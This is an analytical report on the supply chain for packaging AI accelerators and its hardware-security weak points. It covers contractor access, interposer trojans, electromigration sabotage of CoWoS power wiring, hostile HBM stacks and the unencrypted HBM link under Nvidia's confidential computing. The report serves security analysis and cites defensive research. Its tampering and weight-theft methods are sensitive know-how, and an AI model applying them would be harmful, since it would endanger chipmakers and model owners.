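On 16 June, TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC buys advanced packaging and testing from Amkor, with a focus on Arizona. The joint release from Amkor (2026) gives no volumes or prices and does not name a packaging process. ABC15's *TSMC Amkor lock in 10 year deal for advanced packaging* traces the agreement to a 2024 memorandum of understanding, which covered CoWoS according to *TSMC and Amkor Sign 10-Year Deal to Boost US Chip Packaging* (2026). It is reasonable to expect CoWoS work in Arizona, but the public terms don't specify whether Amkor would do the chip-on-wafer step, the on-substrate step or both.

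Under the June agreement, TSMC is Amkor's customer, and Nvidia may have no direct contract with the plant that finishes its chip. Under the July agreement, Nvidia deals directly with Amkor, and the companies describe the work as "full turnkey" packaging and test, meaning one contractor handles the work from incoming silicon to tested part.

None of this capacity was running by late 2026. Amkor broke ground on its campus in Peoria, Arizona, in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. On the July call, management said it expected low use of the new plant in 2028 to reduce profits. Amkor has since raised its planned investment in Arizona from $7 billion to $12 billion, according to AllMind's *Amkor Technology, Inc. (AMKR) Presents at Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology Conference* (2026).

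TSMC also plans to build its own packaging plants in Arizona, two of them according to Roadshowing's summary of its October 2025 earnings call. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona programme, bringing the total to $265 billion, and said the money would pay for packaging fabs as well as wafer fabs. Asked for a timetable, Wei said there was a plan but no firm schedule.

*US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) put the US share of advanced packaging at 3%, even though the country had 25 OSATs. TSMC's Arizona fab has produced Nvidia GPU wafers since October 2025. Until the packaging plants open, wafers that need CoWoS have to be shipped across the Pacific to the same contractors that package Taiwanese-made dies.

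### Test work at King Yuan

King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) tests chips that other companies have made and assembled. It is headquartered in Hsinchu and has large plants in neighbouring Miaoli county. Taiwanese trade press has for years described it as a leading contractor for burn-in and final test of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The Central News Agency report of July 2026 lists it among the companies gaining from TSMC's overflow. Nvidia doesn't publish what share of its GPUs KYEC tests. ASE, SPIL and Amkor also sell testing, so a GPU may stay with its assembler until it ships.

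King Yuan used to have a large subsidiary in Suzhou, China. In April 2024 it announced that it would sell its stake and concentrate on Taiwan, citing geopolitics as one reason. No public information indicates that Nvidia's restricted GPUs were ever tested in Suzhou.

### Interposers from UMC and bridges from Intel

The interposer can come from a company other than TSMC. AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a graphics card from 2015, had a processor die from TSMC, memory from SK hynix and an interposer that the Taiwanese foundry UMC made at its fab in Singapore. ASE assembled the package. TSMC made only the processor die, so any change to the rest of the package would have happened at companies it had no reason to inspect.

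The shortage has brought this arrangement back. AsiaAI.FYI says UMC and Amkor are benefiting from orders that TSMC can't fill. A customer can get a package without CoWoS by buying the interposer from UMC and having an OSAT assemble it, but the people who know the interposer's layout then work at a different company from the people who attach the dies. In the scenarios that Vashistha and colleagues describe, this separation helps the defender because an honest assembler may notice tampering by a dishonest interposer maker.

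Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge, or EMIB, makes the dense connections between neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges instead of an interposer. The bridges sit in cavities in the package substrate, under the edges of the dies. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical vias through the bridges. Intel is aiming it at custom AI chips for customers such as Google and Amazon, according to AsiaAI.FYI. Wei welcomed it on the July call, because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and can sell more of them if someone else packages the dies.

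EMIB puts the sensitive wiring in the substrate rather than in an interposer, which gives the substrate's manufacturer access that it lacks in CoWoS. A customer that splits its orders between CoWoS and EMIB could still have Amkor employees handling both. Intel announced in April 2025 that it was working with Amkor on packaging, and Korean media later reported that Amkor would assemble EMIB packages at Songdo.

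### What each contractor receives

Contracts between these companies are confidential, but a contractor needs at least enough information to do its work. It can't place a die without knowing where the bumps are, or test a package without knowing the correct outputs. The table is an inference from those tasks and from ordinary industry practice.

| Contractor | Parts it receives | Information it needs |
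|---|---|---|
| Interposer maker | Blank wafers | Complete interposer layout |
| Chip-on-wafer contractor | Processor dies, memory stacks, interposer wafers | Bump positions, placement drawings, a map of which dies passed wafer sort |
| On-substrate contractor | Finished modules, substrates, lids | C4 bump positions, package drawing, heating profile |
| Final-test contractor | Finished packages | Test program, pass limits, pin functions |

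None of these contractors needs the circuit design of the GPU die. An on-substrate contractor needs the least information, since it can work from a drawing of the module's underside without knowing what the wires carry. The chip-on-wafer contractor can work out more, because it can tell power connections from memory connections by the pattern of bumps.

The final-test contractor learns more than the assembly contractor about how the chip behaves, though less about the package's geometry. For a modern processor, the test program usually includes patterns for scan chains, which are circuits that let a tester set and read storage elements inside the die. The chip's designer normally writes or approves the program, and a contractor can run it without the source code. Even so, whoever runs it has access to the chip's internal circuits that an assembly worker doesn't have, and knows which faults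 the test would miss.

TSMC has information that its contractors mostly lack. It sees the processor's full layout because it prints the die, and Wei said in July that TSMC has a good idea of its customers' product plans for several years ahead. TSMC also checks the progress, location and racks of the data centres that will use the chips, to avoid making chips that end up in storage. An OSAT that receives a tray of modules from TSMC may know little more than a part number and a delivery date.

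### Who audits whom

Companies normally audit the contractors they pay directly, so a chip designer inspects its foundry and other direct contractors, and the foundry inspects its subcontractors. If that practice holds here, Nvidia would audit Amkor under the July agreement. Under the June agreement, TSMC would audit Amkor, and Nvidia would rely on TSMC or negotiate a right to visit. The companies haven't published their audit terms. In both releases, they give resilience and faster supply as reasons for the agreements and don't mention inspection rights or protection against tampering.

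An ordinary supplier audit might not help much against tampering. It covers yields, process control and cleanliness, and perhaps the protection of customers' designs from theft. Two stricter schemes show that a packaging plant can operate under outside security inspection. The US Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits "trusted suppliers" for military chips, and its accreditation covers packaging and test. Under Common Criteria, an international security standard, evaluators inspect the sites that make and package smart-card chips, including their physical security and handling of keys. Commercial GPUs don't have to go through either scheme.

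A customer's power to insist on more depends on whether it can switch suppliers. When CoWoS lines are full, a designer that stops shipments over a suspicion loses sales, and another customer can take its place in the queue. Shortages also tend to lead to new staff, new machines and hurried approval of new plants.

### What outsourcing does to the risk

Outsourcing can mean that a customer splits its orders among plants that do the same job, or that it sends each chip through several companies that do different jobs.

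Suppose each plant has the same small, independent chance p of having someone able and willing to tamper with chips. If n plants share the orders equally, the chance that at least one has such a person is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, but each plant handles only 1/n of the chips, so the average share of chips exposed is still p. With p at 1%, using four plants instead of one raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 1% to 3.9%, but each compromised plant handles a quarter of production instead of all of it.

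If each chip instead passes through k companies in turn, its chance of passing through at least one bad one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or about 3% for three companies when p is 1%. The 1% is only an illustration, since no one has measured the real figure, but the contrast doesn't depend on it. Using parallel plants limits the damage without changing the average exposure, while adding hand-offs raises the exposure.

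Passing the on-substrate step to an OSAT therefore looks worse than opening a second plant for the whole process. But the calculation leaves out one benefit of hand-offs, that the next company can catch tampering by the previous one. If SPIL assembles a package and King Yuan tests it, someone at SPIL can't simply falsify the final test. A turnkey contractor that does both steps removes this check along with the hand-off, unless the customer tests a sample of the parts elsewhere.

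The weakest assumption is that the plants are independent. ASE and SPIL have the same owner, Amkor may serve both CoWoS and EMIB customers, and competing plants buy machines and materials from many of the same suppliers. Orders are also split unevenly among the plants. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, describes a market that still depends on limited high-end capacity even as demand spills over to other companies. TSMC still has most of the parallel capacity for the chip-on-wafer step of the largest accelerators. A second TSMC plant therefore protects against a rogue employee at one site but not against someone who can change the instructions sent to every site.

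## What a changed interposer could do

The interposer carries all of the GPU's signals. What someone could do by altering it depends mostly on whether it is passive, with only wires, vias and capacitors, or active, with transistors as well. CoWoS interposers are normally passive, so this section starts with changes to the wiring.

### What wires alone can do

In a passive interposer, the signal that comes out of a wire is, to a good approximation, a fixed weighted sum of the present and recent voltages put into that wire and its neighbours. The shape of the metal sets the weights, so changing the shape changes them. Cutting a wire sets its weight to zero. Thinning a wire makes its signal weaker and later. Running two wires close together lets part of each signal leak into the other, an effect called coupling or crosstalk.

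The leak is easy to estimate for a wire that nothing else is driving. If the voltage on its neighbour jumps by ΔV, its own voltage jumps by about

ΔV × C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

where C₁ is the capacitance between the two wires and C₂ is the capacitance between the undriven wire and everything else around it. If C₂ is nine times C₁, a tenth of every swing appears on the undriven wire.

However, a circuit that only produces weighted sums can't respond to one value and ignore another. That takes a switch, and a passive interposer has no transistors to act as one, so it can't be triggered by a certain key. It also can't store a bit after the signal has gone. Its capacitors hold charge, but nothing isolates them from the wiring, so the charge drains away. A memory cell in an HBM die is also a capacitor, but it keeps its charge because a transistor isolates it. A passive interposer can't amplify signals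 either, so any copy it makes is weaker than the original.

An attacker who changed only the interposer's wiring would need a receiver somewhere else to steal data. The H100's memory traffic runs over 5,120 data wires, so tapping one of them would capture one bit in 5,120. Those bits would arrive at about 5 gigabits a second, and the receiver would have to be fast enough to read them. The extra metal would also drain energy from the signal and reflect part of it back, which might cause memory errors that show up in testing.

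*Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (2020) describes a hypothetical attack in which a dishonest packaging plant adds a thin chip beneath the target. The added chip passes the package's signals through and taps them on the way. The plant has to add silicon because copper wiring can't read the signals.

### What changes when the interposer has logic

Chip designers use the transistors in an active interposer for repeaters that refresh a signal on a long wire, for voltage regulators, and for routers that direct traffic between dies. According to *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025), they typically keep the number of transistors to a minimum. The paper lists yields for an interposer with 1% active area that are only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points lower than those for a passive one.

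Defensive designs give the clearest picture of what an attacker could do with such logic. Williams describes "transaction monitors" that sit between each die and the interposer's network. A monitor reads the address of every memory request and the identity of the die that sent it, checks them against a list of permitted regions, and drops any request that isn't allowed. A companion unit checks the data and can block a write that contains a listed value, such as part of a cryptographic key. Other circuits check the messages that keep several processors' copies of memory consistent, and can hide a message from chosen recipients.

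A trojan would also need to read addresses, recognise values and suppress messages. A dishonest maker could put similar circuits in an active interposer and have them copy the key instead of protecting it. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) cites earlier trojans with comparable effects, including one that leaks data from a processor's cache and another that injects false consistency messages until the system can't do useful work. Because an active interposer contains logic, it can also include a trigger that keeps the trojan inactive through final test.

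Logic in the path of the traffic leaves traces, such as added delay. The message checkers Williams describes slowed a 64-core processor by about 4% on average, because each message had to wait while a checker looked up its permissions. A circuit that only monitored the traffic could avoid most of that delay, though it would still draw power. Space would not be much of an obstacle, since the intended logic in one of the designs takes up only 2.68% of the area available for it.

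These designs are for systems in which many processors share memory through routers in the interposer. Today's AI accelerators don't closely resemble those systems. In an H100, wires run straight from the memory controllers to the HBM stacks, with no router in between that could be corrupted.

The silicon bridges in CoWoS-L could narrow that difference. TSMC calls them local silicon interconnects (LSI) and has said that they can be active or passive, depending on the designer's needs and budget (AnandTech, *TSMC's Version of EMIB is 'LSI'*). *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) includes an "Active LSI" from TSMC among its highlights from that year's main circuit-design conference. An accelerator with active bridges would have transistors in the middle of its fastest links, and those transistors would come from a different wafer from the GPU's.

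### Weak points in making the interposer

A passive interposer can still be sabotaged. *Physical Security Roadmap for Heterogeneous Integration Technology*, a 2022 review by three researchers at the University of Florida, examines what a dishonest person could change at each step of the manufacturing process. The researchers consider two kinds of attacker, a dishonest foundry and a dishonest employee at an honest one. They argue that interposers are an attractive target because all of a package's data may pass through them and because making one takes less advanced equipment and skill than making transistors.

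An interposer's vias are fragile, and someone could change their dimensions or leave voids in the copper. The wiring layers can crack or peel away where they meet the vias. The metal pads under the solder bumps form a compound with the solder, and if that compound forms badly, the joint may be unreliable.

| Manufacturing step | What a malicious change could cause | Chance of discovery, in the reviewers' judgement |
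|---|---|---|
| Printing the pattern (photolithography) | Altered wiring, possible data leaks | May escape notice at every later stage |
| Etching holes for the vias | Unreliable vias | Moderate, since X-rays can show voids |
| Growing the insulating oxide | Short circuits, leakage current, early failure | Low |
| Depositing the seed layer | Cracked wiring, early failure | Low |
| Filling the vias with copper | Voids, slower signals, early failure | Moderate, since X-rays can show voids |
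| Polishing | Warping and cracks | High, since later steps reveal the damage |

Photolithography is the only step in the table where an attacker can choose a new circuit pattern. The pattern is printed from a plate called a mask, so a false mask would print the same change on every wafer. Tampering with this step takes more skill than tampering with the others, where an attacker can only degrade the interposers in whichever batch is in the machine.

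A false mask for a passive interposer can only print different wires, so an attacker would still need a receiver to steal data. The reviewers' claim that a false mask could create a backdoor for stealing data therefore goes too far for passive interposers. Vashistha and colleagues are more careful and limit their claim about added trojan logic to active interposers.

The review ranks threats by judgement and reports no experiments. Some of its reasoning fits TSMC poorly. It says that nobody measures the oxide's thickness after growing it, but large fabs routinely measure films on sample wafers. It also argues that defects are so common in packages that no one would suspect an attack. In August 2026 a TSMC vice-president said that more than 98% of its packages with interposers 5.5 times the reticle size were good, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*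 (2026). A bad batch would stand out at that yield, but yield reflects only failures in the factory, and a saboteur would want the altered packages to pass.

The reviewers rely on "The Big Hack", a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek article, to show that such attacks happen. The article alleged that someone had planted tiny malicious chips on Supermicro server motherboards. They treat the attack as established, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence about altered wiring, because it concerns an added chip with its own logic.

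### How a wire wears out

The most plausible result of tampering with a passive interposer is early failure but, as with altered underfill, the failure is hard to time. Electromigration, the slow movement of metal atoms in a wire that carries current, is one process that could delay the failure until after testing.

*Reliability Based Hardware Trojan Design Using Physics-Based Electromigration Models* (Cook, Sadiqbatcha and colleagues, 2019) explains how electromigration damages a wire. Electrons moving through the wire collide with its atoms and push some of them along. This puts the metal under tension at the cathode, where the electrons enter, and under compression at the anode, where they leave. For a long time this has no electrical effect. If the tension reaches a critical level, a void opens and starts to grow. The wire's resistance hardly changes until the void blocks a large part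 of the path. The resistance then either climbs gradually or jumps as the connection breaks, depending on how the wire connects to the layers above and below.

Electromigration also affects the copper wiring layers in packages. Semiconductor Engineering's *Electromigration Performance Of Fine-Line Cu Redistribution Layer (RDL) For HDFO Packaging* notes that the displaced metal forms hillocks at the anode, and that temperature differences along a wire also drive the damage.

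Engineers usually estimate a wire's life with Black's equation:

MTTF = A · j⁻ⁿ · exp(Eₐ / kT)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, j is the current density (current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area), T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Eₐ is the energy an atom needs to move, and A is a constant for the particular wire. The exponent n is about 2, so doubling the current density cuts the expected life to a quarter. Temperature has an even stronger effect. With Eₐ at 0.8 electronvolts, a wire at 80 °C lasts about a fifth as long as it would at 60 °C.

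Black's equation is a fit to test data, and Cook and colleagues warn that one fit doesn't hold over a wide range of currents. It also treats each wire in isolation. In their simulation of a wire with two segments, the expected life was 7.03 years when the currents in the segments flowed in opposite directions and 4.92 years when they flowed the same way. They therefore prefer an equation that follows the mechanical stress σ at each point x along the wire:

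∂σ/∂t = ∂/∂x [ κ (∂σ/∂x + G) ]

Here G is the push from the electrons, which is proportional to the current density, and κ measures how readily the atoms move. As the atoms move, they create a stress gradient that pushes back. When the gradient cancels G, the atoms stop moving. If that happens before the stress reaches the critical level, the wire never fails.

The trojan appeals to a saboteur because ageing itself delays the failure. It has no gates and no trigger, so no test program can set it off by feeding the chip the right data. In the simplest version, the attacker narrows a wire to raise its current density. Cook and colleagues emphasise that this also raises the wire's resistance at once, so the transistors it supplies receive less voltage and slow down, which a tester may notice. They instead proposed layout changes that raise the stress without raising the current density.

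Cook and colleagues wrote about wires inside a chip. An interposer's power wiring is a mesh with many parallel paths, so narrowing one wire there affects the voltage much less.

### The 2025 simulation of a CoWoS power network

*Lurking in the Shadows* (2025), a peer-reviewed IEEE conference paper, tests this idea on a model of a CoWoS-type interposer with four metal layers: two for signals, one for power and one for ground. The researchers targeted the power network because electromigration mainly affects wires whose current always flows in the same direction.

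The attacker narrows a short stretch of a power wire to make it fail within about a day of use. The wire must not overheat during the first tests or noticeably change the supply voltage, and the narrowing must be too small to show up on an X-ray.

The researchers studied the wear with a computer model that calculates current, heat, mechanical stress and the movement of atoms together. They compared an ordinary wire with a narrowed one in a package at 60 °C, at current densities typical of interposers. The ordinary wire barely warmed up, and its weak point was at the cathode, as theory predicts. In the narrowed wire, current crowded into the narrow stretch and heated it. The heat made the atoms move faster, and the point of failure shifted to that stretch. Once a void opened there, even less metal remained to carry the current, so the damage accelerated.

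The X-ray inspection was also a simulation, done with commercial imaging software. The researchers made inspection easier than it would be in a factory by removing the C4 bumps and everything below them, which can block X-rays completely over large areas. They also replaced the GPU die with plain silicon, kept only the wiring layer that contained the change, and chose a region with a clear view. The simulated machine could rotate the sample 360° and had a resolution of about 1 µm.

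This result assumes idealised conditions. Real packages are more cluttered, which makes it stronger evidence that ordinary X-ray inspection would miss altered wires. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) supports the result with X-rays of a P100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, in which the interposer was the hardest region to inspect. The result doesn't rule out detection by other inspections, and the researchers recommend high-resolution X-rays of the interposer on its own, before anyone attaches the dies.

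They then calculated the effect on the chip's supply voltage. The wiring to the chip always loses some voltage, which engineers call the IR drop because it equals the current (I) times the resistance (R). The researchers used a standard circuit simulator to try the change in every segment of the power network and recorded how much the IR drop grew.

| Increase in IR drop | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
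| One altered wire, before it fails | 0.10% | 1.02% |
| One altered wire, after it fails | 2.15% | 19.03% |
| Two altered wires, before they fail | 0.10% | 1.68% |
| Two altered wires, after they fail | 2.47% | 37.27% |

Before failure, the change is so small that a tester would struggle to distinguish it from the normal variation between good chips. It is small because current that meets extra resistance in one wire of the mesh takes another path. Cook and colleagues' objection to narrowing wires is therefore much weaker for an interposer.

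The figures after failure are percentages of the IR drop, which is itself a small part of the supply voltage. Suppose a chip runs from a 1-volt supply and normally loses 50 millivolts in the wiring. The worst case of 1.02% before failure would add about half a millivolt, while the 19.03% after failure would add 9.5 millivolts, or about 1% of the supply. The researchers think an increase of this size may well cause computing errors or make the chip stop working. Whether it would in a particular product depends on how much spare voltage the designers allowed.

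Most of the possible locations have a small effect compared with the maximum, so an attacker who picked one at random would probably achieve little. Finding a damaging location takes detailed knowledge of the technology and the design, which the study assumes the attacker has.

### How far the result applies to an AI chip

The researchers did not build or break a physical interposer. Their first-order voltage calculation includes resistance and assumes a single temperature. It omits capacitance and inductance, which govern how the supply responds when a processor suddenly draws more current. The researchers call for fuller modelling before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

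The modelled system is also much smaller than an AI accelerator. Its power network carries up to 12 amperes in total, while an H100 can draw hundreds, since it can use 700 watts at a core voltage of roughly 1 volt. The H100's power network therefore needs many more parallel paths, and losing one wire should matter less, unless that wire feeds a part of the chip with little margin. The model also has a single silicon interposer, like the H100 but unlike the B200.

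Burn-in is a bigger difficulty, because any deliberate weakness in the interposer has to survive it. By Black's equation, with the researchers' activation energy, a wire that would last a day at 60 °C would last about a quarter of an hour at 125 °C, a common burn-in temperature. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that many of the altered wires would fail in the factory. Cook and colleagues list burn-in as one of two defences against this kind of trojan, along with splitting manufacturing between companies so that none sees the whole design. A wire that outlasted burn-in would probably take weeks or longer to fail in use, and normal variation between parts would spread the failures out.

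The altered wire could only make the chip fail. It can't copy a model's weights, leak a key or change a calculation in a chosen way. Operators of large clusters regularly replace broken GPUs, so one more failure would mean replacing a part and perhaps interrupting some work. A saboteur who wanted to do serious harm would need many chips to fail at about the same time, which is difficult when the timing depends on wear.

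### Who could make the change

A power wire narrowed in the design files would have to get past the designer's own check, which flags wires that carry too much current for their size. *Lurking in the Shadows* therefore places the change later, either during mask preparation or as an edit to a finished interposer. The simulated attacker uses a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits metal on a tiny scale, and alters about one device an hour.

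For most of Nvidia's accelerators, both opportunities arise inside TSMC, which makes the CoWoS interposers as well as the GPU dies. If TSMC as a company wanted to sabotage its customers' chips, the GPU die would be a far better place to do it, because logic there can read data and wait for a trigger. Tampering with a TSMC interposer makes more sense for an individual who can reach the packaging line but not the processor line.

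An employee who prepares masks could alter the wiring of every interposer made with them, but would need to know which wires carry heavy current. A process engineer could weaken a batch by changing a machine's settings. That takes little knowledge of the design, but gives no control over which chips fail or when. A technician in a failure-analysis laboratory may have an ion beam, the training to use it and a legitimate reason to handle single parts, but would find it harder to return an edited interposer wafer to production unnoticed.

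The incentives are different when another company makes the interposer, as UMC does for some packages. UMC never handles the GPU die, so the interposer is the only part of the package its employees could tamper with. They have the complete layout, although they may not know how much current each wire carries. When SPIL does the chip-on-wafer step, it receives interposer wafers made by TSMC. Its staff could reach the wiring before the dies cover it, but they would have to obtain or reconstruct the layout, which they don't need for their job. A contractor that does only the on-substrate step receives the interposer already covered, so an employee there would find it much easier to alter the substrate.

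## Added or swapped dies and the unencrypted memory link

A passive interposer can carry a copy of a signal but can't read it, whereas an added or swapped die could. The company that does the chip-on-wafer step places every die in the package, so its employees have the most direct opportunity to add a die or replace one with a look-alike. What that die could do depends on which wires reach it.

### Which dies someone could add or replace

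The table infers the possibilities from what each part connects to. Nobody has publicly demonstrated any of these attacks on an AI accelerator.

| Part | What it connects to | What a hostile version might do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stack | A fifth of an H100's memory wires, or an eighth of a B200's | Read and alter the data stored in it | Building a working HBM stack |
| Silicon bridge | The wires between two neighbouring dies | Copy or alter traffic, if it has transistors | Keeping up with thousands of fast wires |
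| Capacitor die | The power supply | Sense how busy the GPU is, or disturb its supply | It has no data wires |
| Structural filler die | Usually nothing | Nothing, unless someone also connects it | It needs wires and power from an altered interposer |

The memory stack is the strongest candidate for a malicious swap. It already has power, a controller die with logic, and a legitimate connection to the GPU, so a hostile version would need no extra wires. It could also return false data. GPUs protect their memory with error-correcting codes, but these are designed to catch accidental errors and use no secret key, so the stack could change a value and supply a matching code.

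A packaging plant can't make HBM stacks. It receives finished ones from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, and a substitute would have to match their capacity, speed and heat output well enough to pass every later test. An insider at the memory maker could alter only the controller die, and so is better placed than an insider at the packaging plant. SK hynix announced in 2024 that another company, TSMC, would make the controller dies for its HBM4, the newest generation. TSMC would use a logic process, which has room for more complex circuits.

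A bridge is a small chip with no memory, so it looks easier to replace. But an ordinary bridge is passive, and a hostile one would need transistors and a power connection that the package may not provide there.

### The H100's sixth memory site

Photographs of the H100 show a block the size of a memory stack in the unused sixth memory position. Outside observers generally describe the block as an inactive piece that keeps the package flat and supports the cooler. The position seems an obvious hiding place, because anyone looking at the package expects to see something there.

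The H100's sixth memory site has space for an added die but offers poor access to data. Each stack has its own 1,024 data wires, which run straight to the GPU's memory controllers, so traffic for the other five stacks never passes through the sixth site. The site's own wires, if the interposer includes them, lead to controllers that the H100 doesn't use. A working die placed there would therefore receive no model data unless someone also rerouted the interposer or reactivated those controllers.

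Reactivating them might leave a trace in the GPU's attestation report. Nvidia disables faulty memory channels on some GPUs by programming fuses, and it warns in an advisory that this repair changes the hardware measurements in the report. But the report might not reveal a hostile stack that has the expected number of working channels.

The H200, a later product based on the same GPU design, fills all six memory sites, and the B200 fills all eight of its sites. In those chips, a hostile memory die would have to replace a real one.

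### What crosses the memory link

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They are far too large for the GPU die's own memory, so they are kept in HBM. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, explains that they are in HBM as plaintext and that the GPU needs fast access to them on every pass through the model.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. If each step of output uses every weight, all 70 gigabytes cross the memory link at each step, which takes at least 23 milliseconds at 3 terabytes a second. Users' prompts and the model's intermediate results cross the link too.

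Each of the 5,120 data wires carries about 14 megabytes of the model per step. As long as the weights stay at the same addresses, a wire carries the same bits at every step, so a tap on one wire never collects the rest of the model. A hostile stack would collect more, since it holds a fifth of the H100's memory. But operators spread the largest models over many GPUs. If a model fills a rack of 72 GPUs with eight stacks each, one stack holds about 1/576 of it.

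### Why Nvidia leaves HBM unencrypted

Nvidia's confidential computing is meant to let a customer use a rented GPU without trusting the machine's operator. The host computer's processor encrypts its own memory, and the GPU encrypts everything it exchanges with the host over PCIe. This PCIe encryption uses AES-GCM, which also attaches a tag that exposes any change to the data. Inside the GPU, firewalls block outside access to a protected region of HBM, which can be about 90% of the total, but the data in that region is plaintext.

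Nvidia's white papers set out a threat model, the list of attacks the system is supposed to resist. The threat model in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) includes software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a probe board to PCIe or to the server's ordinary DDR memory. (Security papers often call such a board an "interposer", but it is unrelated to the interposer inside a chip package.) It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. Nvidia doesn't encrypt on-package HBM because it considers that memory safe from common physical tools.

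Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University independently reached the same interpretation. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on an H100 and studied Nvidia's patents and the open part of its driver. They explain that the design does not try to stop an attacker who opens the package and probes the link to HBM, because its designers consider this "highly impractical in real-world scenarios". It therefore relies on access control alone. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from the same group, explains that probing is impractical because the connections are dense, protective layers cover them, and trying to reach them is likely to destroy the chip.

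Both reasons concern someone who starts with a finished package. An employee on the chip-on-wafer line works before the protective layers are applied, and the factory then covers whatever that person has added. Nvidia's judgement may therefore hold for a data-centre technician but not for an assembler.

Nertney's white paper briefly addresses the supply chain, saying that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect meaningful changes made during shipping. For the GPU, these are mainly a device key and attestation, which check the identity of the processor and its firmware but offer little direct evidence about the silicon beside the processor.

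Other designs also assume that HBM is safe. *LÆGIS*, by Yang and Jog, traces this assumption to Graviton, a 2018 design for secure GPUs, and adopts it. To speed up encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU, *LÆGIS* stores in HBM the values that keep each encryption unique. Reusing such a value can reveal information about the data, so a hostile HBM stack that altered these values might also weaken the protection of the PCIe link. *BOLT* (2025), which hides which database entries a program looks up, also relies on HBM being physically secure. It adds that physical protection isn't enough, because programs sharing the memory can still leak information to each other.

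### Blackwell, Rubin and AMD

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, a sister chip, adds encryption for NVLink and HBM. It also notes that no cloud provider then offered a B100 with confidential computing, so its researchers couldn't test the claim. *CloakLM*, published nine months later, describes HBM on Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell as unencrypted.

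Nvidia's own documents lend more support to *CloakLM*. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe encrypted NVLink as new in Blackwell but make no such claim for HBM, and they still exclude sophisticated physical attacks from scope. The paper does mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but the same phrase appears in the 2023 paper on the H100, whose HBM is unencrypted, so it is weak evidence that Blackwell encrypts HBM.

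The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory chips on the circuit board, outside the GPU package. Nvidia's release notes (2025) state that it encrypts traffic to those chips, but include no equivalent statement for the B200, whose memory is inside the package. Nvidia seems to encrypt memory traffic that leaves the package and to trust traffic that stays inside.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says more loosely that model weights are protected the whole time they are in GPU memory. Access control would be enough to make that true without memory encryption, and the paper specifies encryption only for PCIe and NVLink.

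It is less clear whether Rubin, the next generation, encrypts its HBM. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack "encrypts every bus" across its GPUs, CPUs and NVLink network. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes a company representative who claims data security across the same three areas. Neither account specifies whether this includes HBM, and "every bus" could mean only the connections between packages. There is even less evidence about AMD. VentureBeat contrasts Nvidia's built-in confidential computing with AMD's emphasis on open standards in its Helios rack, but doesn't cover how AMD protects HBM.

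### What TEE.fail obtained from server memory

A 2025 attack on ordinary server memory shows how useful access to a memory link can be to an attacker. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device to observe the traffic between a server processor and one channel of its DDR5 memory. They used second-hand equipment and kept the cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier published estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of set-up.

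The traffic they observed was encrypted, but the processors use deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled output. The researchers recovered secret keys by looking for repeats, without breaking the cipher. One was an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted. With that key, they could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's check.

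HBM on an H100 carries plaintext, so an attacker who reached it could read the data directly, without looking for repeats in ciphertext. The history of the cost estimate is also a reason to be cautious about claims that such an attack is impractical.

The comparison with HBM is limited because server memory comes in modules that plug into sockets, so someone can insert a probe and remove it later without damage, whereas HBM wires are buried inside the package. The researchers also controlled the server's operating system, which let them steer the data they wanted through the one channel they could observe. A die hidden during assembly would lack that control unless it worked with software on the finished machine. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope and rely on the data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware.

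### Reading chiplet links with a laser

An attacker may be able to read a buried wire without touching it. In *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*, Deric, Mitard and colleagues (2024) read signals between dies in an AMD/Xilinx FPGA, which has three dies on a passive silicon interposer. They removed the heatsink and lid, then shone an infrared laser through the back of the silicon. A transistor's voltage changes how much light is reflected, so the brightness of the reflection reveals the signal.

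The circuits that drive interposer wires were easier targets than the logic inside a die because their transistors are larger, since a wire several millimetres long needs more current than a short one. The researchers took a couple of hours to find their first targets on the unfamiliar chip, but could then recognise the columns of drivers by eye within minutes.

They also tested whether the chip could detect the laser. The beam warms the circuit slightly and delays its signal, but only by 0.792 picoseconds at full power. A bit on one of the H100's memory wires lasts a little over 200 picoseconds, so that delay would be less than half a percent of the bit's duration. Sensors on the FPGA could measure the delay, but the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish it from delays caused by ordinary temperature variation.

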